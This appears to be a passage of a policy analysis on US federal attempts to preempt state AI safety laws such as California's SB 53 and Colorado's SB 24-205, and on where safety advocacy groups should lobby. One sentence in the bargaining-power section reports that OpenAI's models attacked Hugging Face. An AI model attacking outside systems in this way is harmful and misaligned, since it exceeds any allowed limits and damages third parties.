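- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal law against deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make models change truthful answers.
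- Two White House advisers must draft a preemption bill for Congress.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its legislative framework and asked Congress to legislate that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" and should not punish developers when someone else misuses a model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection, and local governments would still decide where data centers go.

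The FTC was nearly four months late in carrying out its part of Trump's order. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", Broadband Breakfast reports. The reasoning in the order is that a state law can force a model to give a false answer, which deceives the customer, and that federal law already bans such deception. That reasoning is strained. The commission had not adopted the statement by late November.

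| Attempt | What it was | Could it override state law? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Part of a budget bill | Yes, if enacted | Senate removed it |
| Defense bill | Proposed clause | Yes, if enacted | Congress left it out |
| Executive Order 14365 | Instructions to agencies | No | Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado |
| White House framework | Request to Congress | No | No statute |
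| FTC statement | Proposed interpretation | No | Still a proposal |

The two attempts that could have overridden California law failed, and the other three lacked the power to override it. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasts the task force with airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes. The task force instead has to persuade a judge, one state law at a time. An FCC rule could do more if Congress has given the agency authority over AI models, which is doubtful. Broadband Breakfast reported in June that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, have objected to the FCC's preemption efforts.

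### Did the attempts follow California's laws?

California's lead did not provoke the first attempt at federal preemption. When the House committee approved a moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, no state had a frontier safety law. California's SB 53 did not yet contain its safety framework requirement, and New York's legislature had not yet passed the RAISE Act.

The case that California provoked the moratorium rests on SB 1047, which the Legislature had passed nine months earlier. The fight over that bill may well have convinced some companies that they needed protection from state legislatures. But Newsom had vetoed it, and the moratorium's supporters mostly talked about other things. At the May hearing, they complained about Europe's AI Act, competition with China and the more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the states since January. In the remarks Hendrix highlights, the only state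 law that a supporter singled out was Colorado's.

The later attempts fit the claim better. The California Senate gave SB 53 final approval on September 13, 2025. Five days later, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chaired a House hearing, *AI at a Crossroads* (House Judiciary Committee, 2025), whose full title includes the question of whether the country will have a national strategy "or Californication". Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, and Scalise revealed the defense bill plan seven weeks later. Two days after that, the White House was circulating a draft executive order that attacked SB 53.

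But the moratorium's supporters had never given up. Cruz vowed in September to revive it, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. In July, the administration had already proposed in its AI Action Plan to take broadband funding from states with burdensome AI laws, Quinlan notes, so the order's main financial threat predated SB 53 by two months. Republicans were going to try again anyway, though California's law may have given them a new grievance and a title for a hearing.

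After December 2025, the timing of federal actions is much weaker evidence that California provoked them. Trump's order required the task force, the framework and the FTC statement, so they would have appeared whatever California did that spring.

California was pushing harder than ever in the fall of 2026. Newsom signed two AI audit laws in September, and on November 18 his advisers recommended emergency shutdown powers and mandatory testing. The next day, Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand. If California's activity made Congress harsher toward state laws, Congress should have been getting harsher by then. Trahan was probably responding to the elections, but her outline isn't evidence that California provoked Congress.

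### Which laws preemption's supporters had in mind

The moratorium would have covered many kinds of laws besides those on frontier safety. *Policy analysis*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed Colorado's anti-discrimination law, rules on AI in employment, rules on developing foundation models, and parts of many state privacy laws.

Individual supporters often mentioned California. Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, said he believed strongly in federalism but feared what "California and New York" were doing, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). The Club for Growth, a conservative campaign group, didn't want California and Colorado to "regulate AI to death". Neither complaint was specifically about frontier safety. Issa called his home state "part of the problem" but added that all fifty states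 had adopted some form of AI regulation.

The best evidence that frontier laws in particular are a target comes from Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute who testified at Issa's hearing. His *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) ranks priorities for Congress, and the first is to "expressly preempt state regulations related to AI frontier labs and models". He argued that such rules affect the whole country and that state officials lack the expertise and classified intelligence to write them well. He wanted CAISI, the federal testing center, to oversee frontier models instead.

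Thierer repeats R Street's familiar objection to the California effect, that he didn't want "Sacramento and Albany" setting national policy. An advocate of the Sacramento-first strategy would give that same national influence as the reason to work there. If a California law reaches the whole country, people who dislike it can't escape it by living or investing elsewhere, so their obvious recourse is Congress. The strategy therefore inevitably creates some pressure for federal preemption, which should grow with the law's reach.

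The draft of Trump's executive order shows the same concern. According to *Rumored Trump EO*, a transcription of the leaked text, it called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on speculation about catastrophic risk. It also complained that the most restrictive states could dictate national policy. The final version, which Trump signed three weeks later, dropped the criticism of SB 53 and mentioned no state law except Colorado's, as DLA Piper (2025) noted.

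The reason for the change isn't clear. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out that the major developers had mostly supported SB 53 or stayed neutral, so attacking it would have done little for them. But trade groups that represent some of those developers had wanted changes to the bill.

SB 53 was one of the stated justifications in the earlier version of the order, but the White House removed its complaint about California from the final version and barely changed the plan. Both versions contain the task force, the list of state laws, the broadband condition, and the instructions to the FCC and FTC. The final version is a little milder. It limits the broadband penalty to states with "onerous" laws, and says the preemption bill shouldn't override state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI.

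The final order still puts California's law at risk, though. It requires the Commerce Department's list to include laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. An FCC standard for reporting and disclosure would also overlap heavily with SB 53. The White House framework goes further because it opposes state regulation of AI development, which includes SB 53. The FTC's theory threatens California least, since SB 53 doesn't dictate what developers' models may output.

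By summer 2026, state frontier AI laws had become the main target of preemption efforts in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would displace duties in SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts while sparing most other state AI laws. This fits fairly well with the claim that California's lead provokes preemption. But the bill is an odd example of a backlash, because it would also create federal duties stronger than any in SB 53.

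### Colorado's retreat

Federal pressure has hurt Colorado's SB 24-205 more than any other state AI law in force or about to take effect. The law required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, housing and health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and did not address catastrophic risk.

xAI sued to block it on April 9, 2026. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company argued that the law would force it to retrain its Grok model to reflect Colorado's view of fairness. It also objected that the law applied to any system affecting a single Coloradan, wherever its developer was. The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because companies had to prevent unintended discrimination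 but could still discriminate to increase diversity, CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported.

On May 14, three weeks after the department stepped in and before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal government may therefore have helped to weaken a state law without passing a statute or winning a case.

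It is hard to say how much the federal government contributed to the rewrite, because Colorado had been backing away from the law for two years. Polis criticized it in writing on the day he signed it in May 2024, and a year later he endorsed the proposed federal moratorium, Thierer recalls. In August 2025, after businesses and local governments complained about the cost, legislators delayed the start date from February to June 30, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The day after Trump's order, industry lobbyist Jason Hopfer told Colorado Politics (2025) that his members were focused on fixing the law. With the law due to take effect in June, legislators had to act that spring. The suits probably made the rewrite faster and more drastic, but Colorado might have rewritten the law without them.

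California would be harder to pressure than Colorado. Newsom and Becerra both want to strengthen the state's law, and the Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado would not apply to a law about biological weapons and models that escape human control. xAI's complaint about regulating companies in other states would apply more easily to California.

No federal suit against SB 53 seems to have been filed by early December 2026. xAI sued over a different California law, on training data, and a judge refused to block that law in March. It isn't clear that any state has lost broadband money because of the order. The White House helped stop Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill in Utah in 2026. The administration apparently had more influence over a Republican legislature than over Sacramento.

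Other states mostly kept regulating AI. Levy (2026), in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, found lawmakers of both parties still doing so in June. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had worried in 2025 about a "patchwork quilt of regulations", much as Polis had, but he signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

SB 53's survival so far is weak evidence of how a stronger law would fare. The Colorado law that drew the suits imposed a duty of reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have. SB 53 mostly makes developers publish and follow their own plans, and the richest of them have largely accepted it. If California lets officials halt a training run, at least one developer will probably want to fight the law, and the task force will have a more attractive case to bring. Safety organizations should expect stronger laws to carry a higher risk of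 provoking preemption.

### One law among 131

CCIA, the technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. At most three of the bills introduced, or about 0.26%, were California bills on frontier safety. These were SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405, and the last is a loose fit because it covers AI auditors in general. Critics of a state patchwork would have made the same argument without them.

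California would also have remained a target for its other AI laws even if safety organizations had not worked in Sacramento. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 22 AI laws in California and 12 in Utah, according to IVN's *California Lawmakers Push Back*. When Newsom's office attacked the moratorium that summer, it defended the state's bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfake pornography and robocall scams against the elderly.

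A single law that binds OpenAI and Google could matter more to Congress than fifty laws about deepfakes in election ads. But the groups that the Senate Commerce Committee quoted in support of the moratorium hardly mentioned frontier developers. They talked about start-ups with tiny budgets, small businesses, manufacturers and retailers. Repealing SB 53 would do nothing for a typical start-up. Lobbyists may prefer to talk about start-ups because the public likes them better than large technology companies, so their stated reasons may not be their only ones. Still, these groups had many grounds for complaint besides frontier safety.

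The evidence that California's lead provokes federal preemption is thin. The original moratorium came too early for California's lead to have caused it. SB 53 probably strengthened the second push somewhat in late 2025, and it helped make frontier laws the subject of the FRONTIER Act. There is little sign that the federal government would have left the states alone if California had done less.

### SB 53 in the federal drafts

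State law may also improve what Congress offers. SB 53's language appears in the federal bills. Judging by a summary in Broadband Breakfast, the June 2026 House draft used SB 53's terms "large frontier developers" and "frontier AI framework", its $500 million revenue test, and its casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act kept the published framework and SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but replaced the revenue test.

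This shows that the drafters used California's text, or something derived from it. The reuse is valuable because definitions can take months to negotiate, and a developer that has already organized its compliance around a term has little reason to oppose it in Congress.

A federal bill that copies ideas from SB 53 doesn't show that Congress wanted to regulate because California had. Some of those ideas are older than SB 53. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a federal reporting requirement before any California bill did. Developers were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. A congressional staffer starting from scratch in 2026 might well have written a similar bill, perhaps with a different revenue threshold.

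A federal law can copy from California's and still preempt it. The June draft used SB 53's definitions but would have displaced SB 53 for three years. An organization that cares about the duties in SB 53 may be happy with that, but one that wants California to keep adding to them won't be, because the federal law could also block the next California law.

Copying California's text can also weaken bills elsewhere. Governor Hochul used California's SB 53 to replace a stronger bill in New York. This hasn't happened in Congress so far, since both House drafts added the independent audits that California's legislators had cut.

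### The price of preemption

The better argument that state law helps is that it gives Congress bargaining power. Companies want Congress to preempt state laws only if states are passing laws the companies dislike. If states did nothing, developers would have little reason to accept federal audits in exchange for preemption. So the same state laws that increase demand for preemption also let Congress require more in return.

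Federal preemption proposals have come to include more concessions. In May 2025 House Republicans wanted ten years of preemption and offered no safety rules in return. By the end of June, Cruz would accept five years with exemptions. A year later, Obernolte and Trahan proposed three years, with twice-yearly audits and published safety plans. In July 2026 they offered permanent but much narrower preemption and federal power to suspend a dangerous model. Trahan's November outline would override only weaker state laws.

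State laws weren't the only cause. Republicans learned from losing 99 to 1 that they couldn't get preemption without offering something in return. Laws outside California contributed a lot to that vote. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, for example, has a law against using AI to imitate someone's voice or likeness without permission. OpenAI's models then attacked Hugging Face, and Democrats won both houses. Nobody can separate SB 53's effect from the effects of these other events and laws, and it may have been small.

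Obernolte thinks states have a lot of bargaining power, and he sees this as a problem. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported that he blamed state legislatures for blocking a federal privacy law, saying they feel "a creative ownership over their frameworks". He wanted the moratorium partly to prevent the same thing from happening with AI. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) reported that by February 2026 he was saying that preemption and federal regulation had to arrive together, and that he hoped Congress could skip the moratorium.

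The privacy example should worry safety organizations too. States had enough power to stop a federal privacy law they considered too weak, and the country still doesn't have one. If California's lead means that industry must accept federal rules it considers too strict in exchange for preemption, industry may refuse, and Congress may pass nothing. That would be fine for a group satisfied with state law, but a loss for one that wants federal testing with classified information or any other duty that states can't impose.

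### Would holding back have helped?

Advocates wouldn't necessarily have to hold back even if California does provoke Congress, because a law that the Legislature never passes protects nobody, whatever Congress does.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Congress will void all state frontier AI laws, and passing another California law raises it to 15%. The new law would have an 85% chance of surviving, but it would add five percentage points to the risk that Congress voids the existing laws in California and other states. Holding back would be better only if those existing laws were worth more than 17 times as much as the new one (0.85 ÷ 0.05 = 17). That is hard to believe, because the three existing laws mostly require disclosure.

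Now suppose the new law is much more provocative, perhaps a cap on automated AI research, and raises the risk of preemption from 10% to 40%. It would have a 60% chance of surviving and would add 30 percentage points to the risk facing the existing laws. Passing it would still be worthwhile if it were worth more than half as much as all the existing laws combined (0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5). An organization that wants binding limits on dangerous research would probably value it that highly.

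These numbers are invented, and they leave out two harms. Broad preemption could void state laws on child safety, privacy and discrimination, which matter a great deal to the people who fought the moratorium alongside safety groups. It could also stop states from responding to dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Broader preemption would make both harms worse, so the most useful precaution is to keep a bill narrow. A law that covers only a few very rich developers gives Congress a reason to preempt frontier laws, but little excuse to preempt other state laws.

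## Where the next unit of effort does most

Most of the best-known safety organizations work in more than one capital. Public records show roughly how they divide their time, but overrepresent work in Washington because federal lobbying reports are in one place and each state keeps its own.

### How six groups divide their work

Encode co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In *Our values and priorities*, Encode said it was optimistic that success in the home state of the largest technology companies could have a "flywheel effect" on later AI laws. But of the ten staff that Encode listed in July 2026, seven were in Washington and only one, Seve Christian, was in Sacramento. Christian had spent seven years working in the Legislature and was the lead staffer on SB 53. Location is an imperfect guide to what staff work on, since Nathan Calvin runs Encode's state affairs from Washington. Still,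 the Washington side seems to be growing, since Encode's job advertisement *Federal Affairs* is for someone with experience at the level of a congressional chief of staff or committee staff director.

The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 with Encode and Economic Security California Action, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. It has since followed Encode into Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that the two groups hired lobbyists from the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March. They also registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee. Encode gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced his bill in Utah.

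The article, from a conservative outlet, presented this as left-wing money at work in Republican states. Both groups replied that they support legislators of both parties. Outsiders who bring donations and draft bills to a small state capital are easy to attack, which is a drawback of working in many states.

Economic Security California Action works on California policy and has economic aims besides AI safety. Public budget figures are hard to find for both it and the Secure AI Project.

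The other three groups have done much or all of their recorded lobbying in Washington:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, and it hired another outside firm in January 2026.
- The Alliance for Secure AI, which is separate from the Secure AI Project, has a lobbying arm. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026) names three lobbyists and seven measures before Congress in late 2025. At least three of the seven dealt with chips, where states have little power.
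- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has done both kinds of work. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* says it co-sponsored SB 1047 and, in the same year, sent congressional offices 15 proposals for adding AI safety measures to defense and spending bills.

An organization can work in Washington mainly to protect state law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) campaigned there against federal preemption, and its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued against simply enacting California's law nationally. ARI's president, Brad Carson, doesn't oppose preemption in every case. He said in an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that preemption would be a natural part of the constitutional order if Washington found a "comprehensive federal approach".

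Of these six, only Economic Security California Action looks like a Sacramento specialist. That doesn't prove the others chose well, since they had to defend state laws against several preemption attempts, and some may be in Washington because they could hire people there.

### What charities may spend on lobbying

US tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying any legislature. A 501(c)(3), the kind of charity whose donors can deduct their gifts, may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that phrase is vague, many charities opt into a formula in section 501(h) of the tax code. They can then spend on lobbying up to 20% of their first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million on lobbying.

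A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend up to $250,000 of that on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000). Only a quarter of the $250,000, or $62,500, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means asking the public to contact legislators. If a charity under this formula ran a phone campaign like AI Special Session's, most of the cost would probably count against the grassroots limit.

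A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, can lobby without limit for its cause and do some election work, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Many charities set one up as a sister organization, often with "Action" in its name. The largest on the AI safety side is Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Private foundations generally can't earmark grants for lobbying, but they can give public charities general support.

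The formula applies equally to lobbying in Sacramento, Springfield and Washington, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. It does give a charity a reason to save its lobbying money for votes on bills and spend the rest of its budget on other work. Research that presents the facts fairly doesn't count as lobbying under federal tax law, and neither do comments to an agency writing rules. A charity could help California's agencies with the auditing rules due in 2027 without using any of its lobbying limit, although it might have to report the work under California's lobbying law.

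### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an organization can pay for two experienced lobbyists for a year and has to send both to the same place. One way to compare the options is to multiply four numbers:

Value = gain in the chance of enactment × strength × reach × chance of survival

The first number is how much the lobbyists raise the chance that the bill becomes law. Strength is the share of the organization's goals that the bill would achieve. Reach is the share of developers' relevant work that the law covers, and survival is the chance that neither a court nor a legislature removes it. A law that achieved all the organization's goals, everywhere and permanently, would be worth 1. All the numbers below are invented.

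| | Sacramento | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in chance of enactment | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Strength | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Reach | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Chance of survival | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Value | 0.0252 | 0.0189 |

A federal law would be better than a California one in every respect, but two lobbyists are much less likely to change the outcome in Congress. The expected value of their work is therefore a third higher in Sacramento.

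That lead is fragile. If the same two people could add four percentage points to the chance of a federal law instead of three, Congress would tie with Sacramento (0.04 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.0252). Cutting any one of the Sacramento numbers by a quarter would also produce a tie, such as lowering the gain from 10 points to 7.5 or the strength from 0.4 to 0.3. A week of unfavorable amendments might weaken a bill that much.

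Nobody can tell a three-point gain from a four-point gain in advance, or even afterwards, so the difference between 0.0252 and 0.0189 is not a good reason to choose Sacramento. The model is more useful for finding which assumption a disagreement rests on. For example, someone who thinks a strong federal bill has a real chance in 2027 will probably put the federal gain above four points, while someone who expects a veto will put it near zero.

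### Adding the risk to other state laws

If lobbying in California makes Congress more likely to override state laws, the calculation should include the possible loss of other states' laws. Suppose those laws, including any that might pass later, are worth 0.5 on the same scale, a generous value for laws that mostly require disclosure. The Sacramento effort would then break even if it raised the chance of losing them by about five percentage points (0.0252 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.05).

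A weak bill leaves a much smaller margin. If the bill's strength is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the same effort is worth only 0.0063 and breaks even at about 1.3 points.

These figures are for the effort as a whole, which raises the chance of a new law by only ten points. If Congress reacted only to laws that passed, passing the strong law would have to raise the chance of losing the other laws by about 50 points before the effort did net harm, and passing the weak one by about 13. If a loud fight over a bill is enough to alarm companies and Congress, the lower thresholds are closer to correct. There is so little evidence of provocation that a strong bill looks safe in either case.

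Weak bills are a doubtful use of effort because a weaker bill does less good but may provoke Congress just as much. Trade groups that complain about a patchwork of state laws count the laws, and a weak law adds as much to the count as a strong one. But large developers fight hardest against bills that would cost them something, so a weak bill might provoke less opposition. If a bill a quarter as strong also provoked Congress a quarter as much, weak bills would have the same ratio of benefit to risk as strong ones. Both the benefit and the risk would then be small, though, and the two lobbyists could have spent the year on something better.

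Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, has a good answer to this. She told 80,000 Hours that the main gain from the California and New York laws was regulatory capacity in states that could act quickly if the federal government didn't, rather than the safety plans themselves. If passing the weak law raised the chance of a strong one later by ten points, the value of the effort in the model would rise by about 0.0025, or 40%, and the break-even point would move from 1.3 to about 1.8 points. Her argument strengthens the case for a weak bill that creates something to build on, such as an office with staff or a power to write rules, but not for one that only restates what companies have promised.

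Some federal bills could also override the laws worth 0.5. If a federal law overrode all of them, raising its chance of passing by three percentage points would carry an expected loss of 0.015 (0.03 × 0.5), reducing the value of the Congress effort from 0.0189 to 0.0039. Under floor preemption, none of that value would be lost. In this model, the wording of the preemption clause therefore matters more than the choice between Sacramento and Washington.

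### Where the model fails

The biggest problem with the table's calculation is that it treats a bill's strength as fixed and lobbying as a way to get votes. In California, bills have often had the votes, and the fight has been over the text. Suppose a bill already has a 70% chance of becoming law and two lobbyists can raise its strength from 0.4 to 0.5. The gain is 0.0441 (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7), much more than either figure in the table.

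California makes it unusually easy for advocates to work on a bill's text. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that organizations can co-sponsor bills there, and that this let Encode take part in many of the negotiations over SB 1047 and SB 53. She credits hard bargaining with keeping SB 53's coverage of models that companies use only internally, which industry wanted to remove. Encode has an interest in claiming this credit, but the claim is specific and plausible. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to act on the November recommendations, so lobbyists may again be able to do the most by working on bill text in 2027.

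The model also values each route independently, although the routes affect each other. Revanur thinks Encode's job was easier in New York and Illinois because California had already acted, and that opponents of preemption will bargain with Congress only for something better than the states already have. If she is right, part of the value of a federal law should be credited to the work in Sacramento. A federal ceiling, however, would make the California law less likely to survive.

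A copy of California's law in another state helps only if California's law fails and the copy survives. With the earlier invented risks of 10% for each state and 20% for Congress, that happens about 7% of the time. If two lobbyists could raise the chance of passing the copy in a smaller legislature by 30 percentage points, their work would be worth only about 0.008 (0.30 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.072).

If they used the same 30 points to pass a duty that California lacks, and that duty added 0.1 of strength, the value would be 0.0189, the same as for Congress. Encode took this approach when it lobbied to put third-party audits into the Illinois law.

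Defense against federal preemption is missing too. If a lobbyist lowers the chance of broad preemption by three percentage points, and the state laws at risk are worth 0.5, the gain is 0.015. That is close to the value of lobbying for a new federal law, and it probably explains much of why groups best known for state work have staff in Washington.

Finally, an extra group adds less in a capital already crowded with lobbyists. In 2025, 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists (26%) worked on AI, up from 11% in 2020, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. AI work brought Washington's lobbying firms more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, and more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists for the first time (Oprysko, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, 2026). Truthout puts the typical lobbying budget of groups focused on AI governance in the low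 six figures a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That is about 40 times what Encode and the Secure AI Project spent in Nebraska over roughly ten weeks.

But most of those 3,570 lobbyists were not working on catastrophic risk, and some of the money supports efforts to reduce it, since Anthropic's lobbying includes safety standards. A congressional office may hear from fifty people a month about AI but only one about models escaping their developers' control. An organization should count the people already making its own argument to the legislators it wants to reach. By that measure, Sacramento may soon be crowded too, with a governor, several legislators and two leading developers asking for more regulation.

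### A mixed strategy

Revanur's advice for uncertain situations, "if you do everything, you will win," can work for a movement, but an organization with ten staff can't do everything. If it divides them evenly among capitals, it may end up without anyone who knows a capital's appropriations staff by name.

A group that wants duties on frontier developers would do better to send the largest share of its staff to Sacramento in 2027, mainly to defend the text of the bills that come out of the November report. A smaller share would work in Washington on the preemption clause, which could undo everything else. Any remaining staff would go to one other large state to pass a duty that California has dropped, rather than one it already has.

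Given the legislative calendars, one person could work in Springfield in the spring and be in Sacramento by summer. Illinois passed its audit law in May, while the amendments that weakened SB 53 came late in California's session.

The shares should change with events. If Republican senators sign on to a federal bill with floor preemption, the organization should move people to Washington quickly, because the chance may not last. If Becerra's bill is certain to pass with its text intact, another lobbyist in Sacramento can add little. If the bill is weakened until it requires only what companies already do, the staff would be more useful in Illinois or New York.

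Some groups should still specialize. Two lobbyists who split their time among three capitals will probably be ineffective in all of them. Seven years of experience in California's Legislature helps a lot in Sacramento but little in Congress, so an organization built around someone like Christian should think hard before sending them elsewhere.

A specialist needs to know that someone else is covering the rest of the work. One easy way to find out is through the monthly calls that Encode's Adam Billen runs for the groups fighting preemption. Alternatively, a funder can cover both by paying for one group that knows Sacramento and another that knows Congress.

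That makes specialists riskily dependent on funders. The Center for AI Policy worked only on Congress. Its three lobbyists had reported $531,720 in spending since 2024, according to Legis1. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote in an appeal for donations that the group's usual funders had turned it down and that it would have to close within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.
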